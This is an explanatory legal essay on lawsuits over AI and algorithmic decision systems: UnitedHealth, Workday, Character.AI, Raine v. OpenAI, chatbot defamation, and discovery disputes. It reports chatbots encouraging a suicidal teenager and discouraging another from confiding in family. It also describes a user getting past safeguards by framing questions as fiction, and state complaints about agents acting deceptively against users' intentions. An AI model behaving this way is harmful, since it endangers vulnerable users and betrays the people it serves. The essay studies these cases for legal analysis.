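In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who worked at Walmart tried to sue the company for sex discrimination in pay and promotion on behalf of about 1.5 million people. Walmart had left most of those decisions to local managers. The Supreme Court held that giving managers this discretion was not a common policy that would let the women sue as a class, because different managers could have had different reasons for their decisions.

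Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, are suing the insurer State Farm under the Fair Housing Act for subjecting Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. Their complaint cites a 2021 survey in which white customers were almost a third more likely to have a claim processed within a month, and Black customers were 39% more likely to have to send extra paperwork. The Act, like Title VII, allows disparate-impact claims, so the homeowners don't have to prove intent. In September 2023 a federal judge in Chicago let part of the case go ahead.

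State Farm has admitted using "almost two dozen" automated or rules-based tools to route claims and help identify possible fraud. But it says its employees handle each claim at their own discretion, the same argument that worked for Walmart. If the judge agrees, Huskey and Wynn may have to sue only for themselves. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* treats the question as still open in 2026.

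Losing class certification would not formally stop Huskey and Wynn from examining the tools, but they would have to pay for experts out of whatever a couple of delayed insurance claims are worth. State Farm could also argue that data about other customers' claims was no longer relevant. Losing that data would be serious because a disparate impact only shows up across many customers. The survey can't replace the data, as it doesn't separate the software's effect from the employees'.

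Under the *Dukes* rule, the more a company lets one algorithm decide, the easier it is for the people affected to sue together. This gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer to each decision, because doing so strengthens their argument against a class action even if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the algorithm. But each chatbot user has a different conversation, so Tarnwick could probably oppose a class of patients without mentioning human discretion.

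### What UnitedHealth promised its patients

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is about nH Predict, a model that estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth used it for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. Patients and their families say the company cut off care they needed because the model predicted a shorter stay. UnitedHealth says nH Predict was only a guide.

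The defence created a problem for UnitedHealth because its policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. If the model was making them instead, the company had broken its contract. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim, in Minnesota, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the plaintiffs continue with claims of breach of contract and related bad faith. To decide those claims, a court only has to find out whether UnitedHealth did what its documents said. The case moved to discovery, and what role human reviewers actually played is now a central question.

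The most quoted figure in the case, an error rate of about 90% for nH Predict, is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it sounds. It is the share of denials overturned when patients appealed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate across all patients could be much lower. It could also be high, since many patients were too ill to appeal or died first. The plaintiffs' allegation that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the model's prediction is more useful, because if the company's records confirm it, the physicians had very little left to decide.

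### Workday and the employers who use it

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplied the software and that the employers made the hiring decisions.

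Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, dismissed Mobley's first complaint but allowed most of a revised one to proceed in July 2024. She held that employers might have delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make Workday their agent and therefore liable under federal discrimination law. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. supported Mobley's case because it suggested that no person had read the application. Lin warned that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

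In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age discrimination claim as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to opt in to. The test at this stage is more lenient than the one in *Dukes*. Workday objected that employers used its tools in different ways, but Lin thought the applicants had enough in common because they were all challenging Workday's own system for scoring and ranking candidates. In July she extended the group to people screened with HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired, and told the company to identify the customers who had enabled them.

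Lin has not yet decided whether the software disadvantages older applicants. But the plaintiffs' suit against the developer, which supplies the same software to many employers, survived the argument that someone else had made the decisions.

### Responsibility and influence

Courts have good reason to insist on a human or a company as the responsible party, because an AI system has no money and can't be deterred by a lawsuit. If Air Canada had been able to pass the blame to its chatbot, Moffatt would have had a claim against software that couldn't pay, and the airline would have had less reason to correct the chatbot's answer. Companies would also have an incentive to automate their riskiest decisions. Rivers and Lin both avoided these problems by treating the software as part of how a company acts.

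These rules cause problems when a court identifies a responsible person and stops asking what influenced that person. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. An officer, doctor or judge can have the legal authority to disagree with a program but rarely do so. If the program makes the same kind of error thousands of times, its effect may be far greater than any one user's, but each case looks like an individual decision.

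High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are approving recommendations without checking them, because the software might usually be right. A company could test this by adding some recommendations it knows are wrong to the normal workload. Reviewers who catch 45 out of 50 are making decisions, while reviewers who catch only three are leaving most decisions to the software.

Plaintiffs will rarely have such a test, but they can ask for the records that come closest: how long reviewers spent on each file, how often they overruled the software, and what happened to those who did so often. They are more likely to get these records if their claim depends on what the human did. The Lokken plaintiffs had a written promise that physicians would decide, and a plaintiff in a similar case should look for one in the policy, the privacy notice or the company's advertising. Without one, the time stamp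 on a rejection letter may be the best evidence available before discovery.

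## Chatbot injury and defamation claims that pass the first motion

The patients suing UnitedHealth got past the first motion because the company had made them a written promise. People injured by a chatbot rarely have one, so most sue over the product's design. Design claims avoid several of the earlier barriers. An injured user has standing, Section 230 offers a company little protection for features it built itself, and the court doesn't have to decide who wrote the chatbot's reply. Design claims also raise the question of whether a different design would have been safer, which a judge can seldom answer from the complaint.

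### What an injured user has to prove

State law governs these claims, so the details vary. For a design claim, the plaintiff must show that the product's design was defective and that the defect caused an injury. Courts use two main tests for a defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product, when used in a foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account what a safer design would have cost. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. In California, once a plaintiff relying on the risk-utility test shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

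Under the consumer expectations test, Marsh's claim would depend on whether ordinary users expect a chatbot to endorse stopping epilepsy medication. Under the risk-utility test, his expert could offer the variant trained without user ratings, which endorsed stopping far less often. Tarnwick would probably reply that the variant is worse at everything else people use the chatbot for.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known about a danger that users would not recognise. The plaintiff must also show that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury, which is often the hardest part to prove. If Tarnwick printed "check medical information with a doctor" under every reply and Marsh ignored it, he would struggle to show that stronger wording would have changed his mind.

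To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. The Tarnwick employee's warning email would be good evidence of a breach, since the company released the model anyway.

Lawyers usually plead all of these claims together. In Edelson PC's complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. She claims defective design, failure to warn and negligence. She also claims negligent entrustment, which is normally alleged against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver.

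### Why it matters whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability, which covers defective products even if the company was careful, does not normally apply to services, so a plaintiff injured by one usually has to prove negligence. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and OpenAI says in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service.

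Losing this argument doesn't always end a case. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the strict product liability claims against social media companies but let the users sue for negligence over much the same features. The 2026 verdict against Meta and Google came from that group of cases.

The label also affects what evidence the court needs. Strict liability is about the product, so the natural evidence is a test of it (level 3). Negligence is about the company's behaviour, which a plaintiff might prove with emails and meeting notes (level 2) without anyone testing the model. If courts decide that chatbots are services, trials may therefore reveal more about what developers knew and less about how their systems behave.

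Calling a chatbot a service can create other problems for a developer. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, an insurer complains that someone without a lawyer used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that the insurer presents OpenAI as a service provider with professional obligations and accuses it of practising law without a licence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

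Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted to conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*, quit his basketball team and withdrew to his bedroom. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024, he asked one of the characters what would happen if he could "come home" to her right now. The character encouraged him to, and he died by suicide moments later.

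Those last messages don't mention death, and a model continuing a love story might have produced the same reply. The complaint also describes earlier remarks by characters about suicide. But under a design claim nobody has to decide what the model "meant", only whether the company should have built a product that recognised the danger, or one that a 14-year-old couldn't use in this way at all.

Megan Garcia, Sewell's mother, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

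On the product question, Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. But a Florida judge had held that Lyft's app was a product in a man's lawsuit over a crash, which alleged that the app had distracted the driver. Conway drew the same line, treating Character.AI as a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering and saying "Uhm". Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these defects.

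The company argued that it owed Sewell no duty because it had no special relationship with him that would oblige it to prevent his suicide. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for a duty of the kind a hospital owes a patient in its custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and Garcia repeatedly alleged in her complaint that the defendants knew the risks. The warning claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

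The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how it resembled them. Conway also cited Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about decisions left to AI.

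Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called the statement about speech clearly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the real question is who the speaker was. He also considers the line between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This criticism fits some of the alleged defects better than others. A character's "Uhm" is part of what it says, so a judge could hardly order its removal without editing the conversation. But a missing age check has nothing to do with what any character says. Goldman argued that courts can't require age checks either, but the Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites, which weakens his argument.

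Google remained in the case for two reasons. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component of the product, because the founders had built the underlying model at Google and it had provided the computing power. She also alleged that Google had knowingly helped distribute a defective product, citing internal research on the dangers of an earlier model, LaMDA. Goldman pointed out that Conway couldn't consider what Google or Character Technologies had done about those dangers afterwards. If they had fixed the problem, Google might have won at summary judgment.

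Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the court had power over the two founders.

All of this was at level 1. Conway took the facts from the complaint and did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, which the order misdates to 2025. Conway did decide whether the chatbot was a product for claims about the app's design, though another judge would be free to disagree. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, understates the ruling by saying that the question remained open.

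### Why both sides settled

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings gave no details and did not admit liability.

A defendant that loses its motion to dismiss has several reasons to settle. It can't automatically appeal in federal court, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says that defendants then face broad discovery into their design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. It adds that the pressure to settle can come more from the unpredictability of verdicts than from the likelihood of losing.

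Plaintiffs have their own reasons to settle. Garcia could still have lost on causation, on whether the chatbot was a product, or on free speech, perhaps after years of appeals. Discovery can also be painful for a family. In another case, OpenAI asked the parents of a boy who had died for footage of his memorial services and a list of attendees.

Suppose both sides in Marsh's case think he has a 30% chance of winning $5 million, and that a trial would cost him $600,000 and Tarnwick $1 million. On average, the trial is worth $900,000 to Marsh ($1.5 million minus his costs) and costs Tarnwick $2.5 million ($1.5 million plus its costs). Both are better off with any settlement between those figures. If a trial would also make public emails that could help forty other injured users, Tarnwick may pay Marsh well over $2.5 million to keep them private, which would hurt those users.

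A confidential settlement usually keeps the amount secret, and can also hide any promise to change the product and anything the lawyers had learned from each other's documents. In Garcia's case, the public doesn't know what Google's internal research on LaMDA contained beyond the passages quoted in the complaint, or whether anyone tested how the characters responded to other teenagers in distress. Garcia (2025) had told a Senate subcommittee about a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Company records could have shown what the memory stored about Sewell and how the app used it.

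Meta and Google went to trial in the Los Angeles social media case, so a jury heard evidence about Instagram and YouTube. Snap had settled with the plaintiff a week before jury selection, and TikTok agreed to settle hours before it, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Neither Snap nor TikTok disclosed its terms.

### Raine and the California cases

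Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of talking to ChatGPT about his plans. They say the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him plan his death. Their design claim is unusually specific. They allege that before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide and instructed the model to assume users had good intentions. They also say OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages for self-harm and the company did nothing.

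Similar lawsuits followed, and in February 2026 a California court put twelve of them before a single judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) include suits first filed in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and a single ruling on it could affect all 33.

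Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, may have to answer the same question in a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly influenced by ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the case dismissed or paused because of a related one in state court, but he refused in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

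OpenAI's defence in *Raine* starts with causation. In November 2025 the company said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had also found information on a suicide website and through another AI service, and that ChatGPT had referred him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide.

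OpenAI could also make a statistical argument. It estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week, more than a million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning. Among so many people at risk, some would have died even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, or made suicide less likely on average. The number of lawsuits is therefore very weak evidence of whether the chatbot causes deaths.

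That argument is much less useful against a family with a full log of the conversations. A chatbot could help most people in distress and still have made things worse for Adam. The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but they don't make up for the other replies, and their effect depends on what the chatbot said next. An expert could send Adam's messages to the model with and without the missing safeguard and compare the replies. This would show how the safeguard changed the replies, but not what Adam would have done after reading different ones.

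A chat log can also be misleading without a basis for comparison. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. According to the lawsuit, the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas without being asked. But both words are common in discussions of ancient ethics, and Mathias had mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius. To judge whether 32 is a lot, a court would need to know how often ChatGPT uses these words with other people who mention that book. The family's other allegations, such as that ChatGPT helped Mathias schedule posts to appear after his death, don't depend on that comparison.

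OpenAI's other main argument is misuse. It says Adam broke its terms of service and got around the safeguards by pretending to ask on behalf of a fictional character. Misuse is a good defence when a company couldn't reasonably have expected it, but a design must usually account for foreseeable misuse. If a teenager can get past a safeguard with one sentence about a story, that ease is evidence about the design. It would be simple to measure by sending the same questions a few hundred times with and without that sentence.

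As of early 2026, the court in *Raine* had not ruled on duty, defect or causation, according to Mondaq. The case was still at level 1, even though the complaint quotes the conversations at length.

### When a user attacks someone else

Causation is harder to show when a user harms another person. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her case, arguing that it couldn't have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI also raised a free speech defense, and the widow replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

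Older law supports OpenAI's position. People generally have no duty to control strangers or warn those strangers' victims, and a deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation. New York's highest court relied on similar reasoning when it ruled for Meta, Google and Reddit in the Buffalo case, although its decision doesn't bind a Florida court.

A broad duty to warn could also do harm. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its monitoring software detects 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, many of them novelists, students or people who are just angry. If the company reported them all to the police, about one report in a thousand would be correct.

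The widow's case would be stronger if she could show that OpenAI had been told about this particular man. Knowledge is also central to the stalking case, where the woman's lawyer says OpenAI refused for months to act against her ex-boyfriend, while OpenAI says it suspended his account the day it learned of the situation. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That case got close to level 2 almost immediately because the woman said she was in danger.

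A rule that depends only on what the company actually knew rewards a developer for not looking. A developer that monitors conversations for threats creates records that a plaintiff can use against it, while a competitor that monitors nothing can truthfully say it didn't know. Courts can reduce this incentive by asking what a reasonable developer would have known. Conway's approach to duty in *Garcia* would allow that, because it depends on the general risk the company created, not on whether the company knew about one user.

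### Florida and eight other states

States can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation by suing for deception. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate lawsuits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October complaints share the same lawyers and many identical passages. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They give examples involving suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

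The states object to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a few terrible conversations would be weak evidence that the description was misleading. Both sides would therefore have good reason to measure how often ChatGPT fails, so a deception case could produce better evidence about reliability than an injury case does.

The October complaints also come unusually close to addressing AI alignment. They describe "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against the user's intention, and cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Nine states are suing in nine state courts, and Bernard and Hendrix expect many of the same claims to proceed in parallel, so judges could reach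 different answers on nearly the same allegations.

### Two defamation cases

If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person can sue for defamation without challenging the chatbot's design. The plaintiff must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. Private individuals normally need to prove only negligence, while public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

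Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. When Riehl tried again, it produced a summary saying Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

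In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on several independent grounds. She held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT screen warned about errors, the chatbot had said it couldn't read the link, and Riehl had a copy of the real complaint. On fault, she relied on evidence that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors and warned users about those that remained. Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and Cason refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself. She also found no actual malice and no recoverable damages.

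The case reached level 2. Cason had the text of the conversation, sworn testimony and an expert's account of OpenAI's efforts, but nobody had independently measured how often ChatGPT invents accusations against real people. Her finding about fault concerns how hard OpenAI tried and doesn't show how well its efforts worked.

Her reasoning about warnings also depends heavily on Riehl's circumstances. He had seen ChatGPT contradict itself and could check the answer against the document. An employer who asked a chatbot about a job applicant might have neither advantage. A general warning that some answers are wrong wouldn't help the employer tell which ones, and the applicant might never find out why they were rejected.

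Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has so far done better in his suit against Google. He says its chatbot Bard falsely called him a child rapist, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the case proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary defamation principles and left the new questions for later.

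The two rulings don't conflict, because they came at different stages. Judge Cason had evidence about warnings, the reader and OpenAI's precautions. Judge Adams had only the complaint, so *Starbuck* is at level 1. Google could still win with the same kind of evidence that OpenAI used.

Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. Judges at this stage accept even doubtful facts, so Adams wouldn't rule out, before any discovery, that the system "can review and understand its own programming". But the chatbot's statement is very weak evidence. A language model has no reliable access to its developers' reasons for training it in a certain way, and it can generate false claims about them just as it can about a person's criminal record. Google's training records and internal messages would be much better evidence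 of any deliberate bias, and Starbuck's lawyers can now ask for them.

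## Getting access to the model, the logs and the documents

Starbuck's lawyers still have to say which records they want. Google can object, and a judge then decides. Much of what a court learns about an AI system depends on disputes like these, which lawyers argue in letters and short hearings long before any trial.

### What a company has to hand over

In federal court, each side can demand anything that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, except privileged material such as confidential legal advice. Relevance is usually easy to show. To decide what is proportional, the judge considers how much is at stake, how much the evidence would help, what each side can afford, which side already has the information, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. The rules also cover testing, so Marsh can ask to run Tarnwick's model.

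Marsh should easily get the log of his own conversations, which Tarnwick can find at almost no cost. If he asks for every conversation in which any user mentioned medication, Tarnwick will say that removing the names from ten million conversations would cost more than his claim is worth, and that the other patients never agreed to share theirs. A judge might instead order Tarnwick to give him a random sample of 5,000, which would be enough to estimate how often the chatbot endorses stopping a drug.

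The judge often has to rely on the record holder's account of what producing the records would cost. In a case about MiDAS, software through which Michigan had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, the state agency proposed to open its records one screen at a time, print each page and scan it. Opposing lawyers said a single database query would be enough. The judge couldn't tell who was right without hearing from technical staff, but held that the agency could not use its better knowledge of its own data to obstruct the search.

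In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, authors asked for the raw data from which Meta had selected examples for fine-tuning its Llama models. The judge refused, relying on a passage in Meta's technical paper that called the raw data "massive" compared with what the company had used. Meta had written that passage to explain why a few good examples work better than many poor ones. Later, in a document Meta had handed over, the authors came across a link to two internal databases that the company had never searched. The judge ordered a search only after he had ruled for Meta on whether the training was lawful.

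### Needing evidence to get evidence

Suppose Marsh asks for Tarnwick's internal tests on medical advice, and Tarnwick replies that he hasn't shown that any such tests revealed a problem. He can't show that without seeing them. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Sarah Cen, Hannah Ismael and Lucia Zheng use "privatization of proof" to describe this situation, in which a company controls the evidence and can demand a justification for access that requires information found only in that evidence.

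In a suit by homeowners over State Farm's claims software, a magistrate judge limited the first phase of discovery to identifying the company's tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages, but its lawyers stopped witnesses from answering basic questions about how the tools worked, saying the questions went beyond the first phase. The company then argued that the record already showed there could be no class action. In June 2025 the court rejected that argument and ordered the second phase to proceed.

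A company can also say that the evidence doesn't exist. In Mobley's case, Workday told the court that it had no evaluation data because its tool was "an algorithm, not a model". If courts accept such answers, a developer is safer in litigation never testing for bias.

Cen and colleagues list seven kinds of access that the two sides usually have in very unequal amounts. In Marsh's case they might look like this:

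| Kind of access | Tarnwick | Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Model | every version, including the weights (the numbers that determine its replies) | the current version, through a chat window |
| Data | training texts and user ratings | none |
| Documentation | design records and test results | public blog posts |
| Logs | all users' conversations | his own conversations |
| Expertise | the engineers who built the model | one hired expert |
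| Computing power | data centres | what the expert can rent |
| Infrastructure | software for running and analysing large tests | what the expert can build |

Courts and companies mostly argue about the first four. But if Tarnwick gave Marsh only the weights, Marsh would have an enormous file he couldn't run. One kind of access can often replace another, though. With enough computing power and permission to send the model thousands of questions, his expert could measure its behaviour without seeing the weights. Tarnwick might prefer that too, since it wouldn't have to reveal its most valuable secret.

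The three researchers chose their cases partly from those they already knew, so the paper is better evidence of how the circle works than of how often it stops a lawsuit. But for one program, they traced every dispute over access they could find.

### The source code of a DNA program

TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, analyses samples that contain several people's DNA and reports a likelihood ratio. A ratio of one million means the sample would be a million times more probable if the suspect's DNA were in it than if it were not. Prosecutors use these figures in court, and defendants have repeatedly asked to see the source code that produces them.

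In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court cancelled a trial judge's order that Cybergenetics disclose the code for TrueAllele. The court doubted that the defence expert needed the code, because her statement showed that she understood the program's method and the company had described it in patents and articles. The court also relied on published studies of the program's accuracy and on testimony from Mark Perlin, who developed the program and had a financial interest in it.

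A description of a method doesn't show whether the code carries it out correctly. The best example is FST, a similar program used by New York City's crime laboratory. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the release of its code to the defence in an unrelated prosecution. An audit found that the program discarded data from some DNA locations that carried little information. Neither the published method nor the documentation mentioned this step, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty.

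Suppose a program calculates a ratio for each of 15 locations and multiplies the ratios together. At one location the evidence points slightly away from the suspect, with a ratio of 0.5. If the program drops that location, the final figure doubles. If it drops three such locations, the figure is eight times too high, and the printed result still looks normal.

The FST audit helped persuade a New Jersey appeals court to order access to TrueAllele's code in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The court also noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that Perlin was an author of six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals. The version used against Pickett was newer than any version in those studies. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence see the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, and take only handwritten notes.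 The reviewer would have needed $3 million of insurance and faced an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

Pickett's success was unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to TrueAllele's code, and the courts refused it in 21. Which test a state uses for admitting scientific evidence seems to have made little difference, since the three courts that granted access each applied a different one. All three decisions are fairly recent, and in each case the defence could point to errors that an independent review had found in comparable software.

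The *Pickett* court called the earlier rulings a "house of cards" because each had relied uncritically on the same evidence from the developer, so the 21 refusals shouldn't be counted as 21 independent judgments that the code was sound. They are also a poor guide to Marsh's case because they come from criminal cases, where defendants usually have narrower rights to discovery than parties in a civil suit. Marsh would also learn less from source code. An auditor can read a line of code that discards data, but nobody can find the line in a language model's weights that recommends stopping epilepsy medication, so Marsh needs to run the model.

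### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis had even less information when he challenged COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The company that made it treated the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting, and COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores along with other factors and sentenced him to six years in prison.

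In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using Eric Loomis's risk scores at sentencing did not violate his right to due process, even though the company that made the software kept its method of calculating them secret. Loomis could check the 21 facts about his criminal history that went into the scores, see the scores themselves and read the company's public guide. The court also relied on studies from other states, including one of offenders in New York, while acknowledging that nobody had completed one for Wisconsin.

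By checking the facts, Loomis could have found errors such as an arrest counted twice, but not how much of his score came from his own conduct and how much from things like his age or neighbourhood. To find that out, he would have had to change one fact at a time and rerun the program, and the court didn't order anyone to let him do so. It required future reports to warn judges that the program was secret and had not been checked on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads that warning knows that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much.

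### The New York Times and OpenAI's data

In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2023, the plaintiffs could afford to keep asking for evidence. The Times and other publishers wanted to know how many of their articles OpenAI had used in training and how often ChatGPT repeated them. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training data. It offered to let the publishers search the data themselves on computers it controlled, in a room in San Francisco that the judge called "the sandbox".

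The publishers had spent more than 150 hours on their searches when, on November 14, 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer tell which results belonged to which articles. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times had requested the change that caused the loss, was wrongly storing its searches on a temporary drive, and only had to run them again. Even by that account, the publishers had to repeat weeks of work because they were using their opponent's equipment.

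The publishers then sent OpenAI nearly 500 million formal requests to admit or deny facts about its training data, which OpenAI called unreasonable. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would search for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Searching for sequences finds exact copies on other websites but misses thoroughly reworded articles. It also needs a threshold for how much text must match, because unrelated articles share common phrases such as "according to people familiar with the". When the Times later asked for a ruling, it claimed only articles in which 80% of the three-word sequences matched and the two texts shared a run of 16 words.

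### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The publishers suing OpenAI needed users' conversations because only those could show how often ChatGPT repeated the copied material in practice. In November 2024 they learned that OpenAI had not been preserving these logs for the lawsuit. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting them. OpenAI objected that this would force it to keep chats that users had chosen to delete. That privacy objection is serious because the users had nothing to do with the case. The general preservation order ended that September.

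The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and settled for OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed. OpenAI then resisted producing the whole sample, and Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. The version it delivered in December had 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

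OpenAI has demanded records too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company asked for the prompts the Times had used to make ChatGPT reproduce articles for its complaint. A plaintiff who tests a chatbot should keep every attempt, including the failures, because 20 copied passages in 25 attempts would show far more frequent copying than 20 in 25,000.

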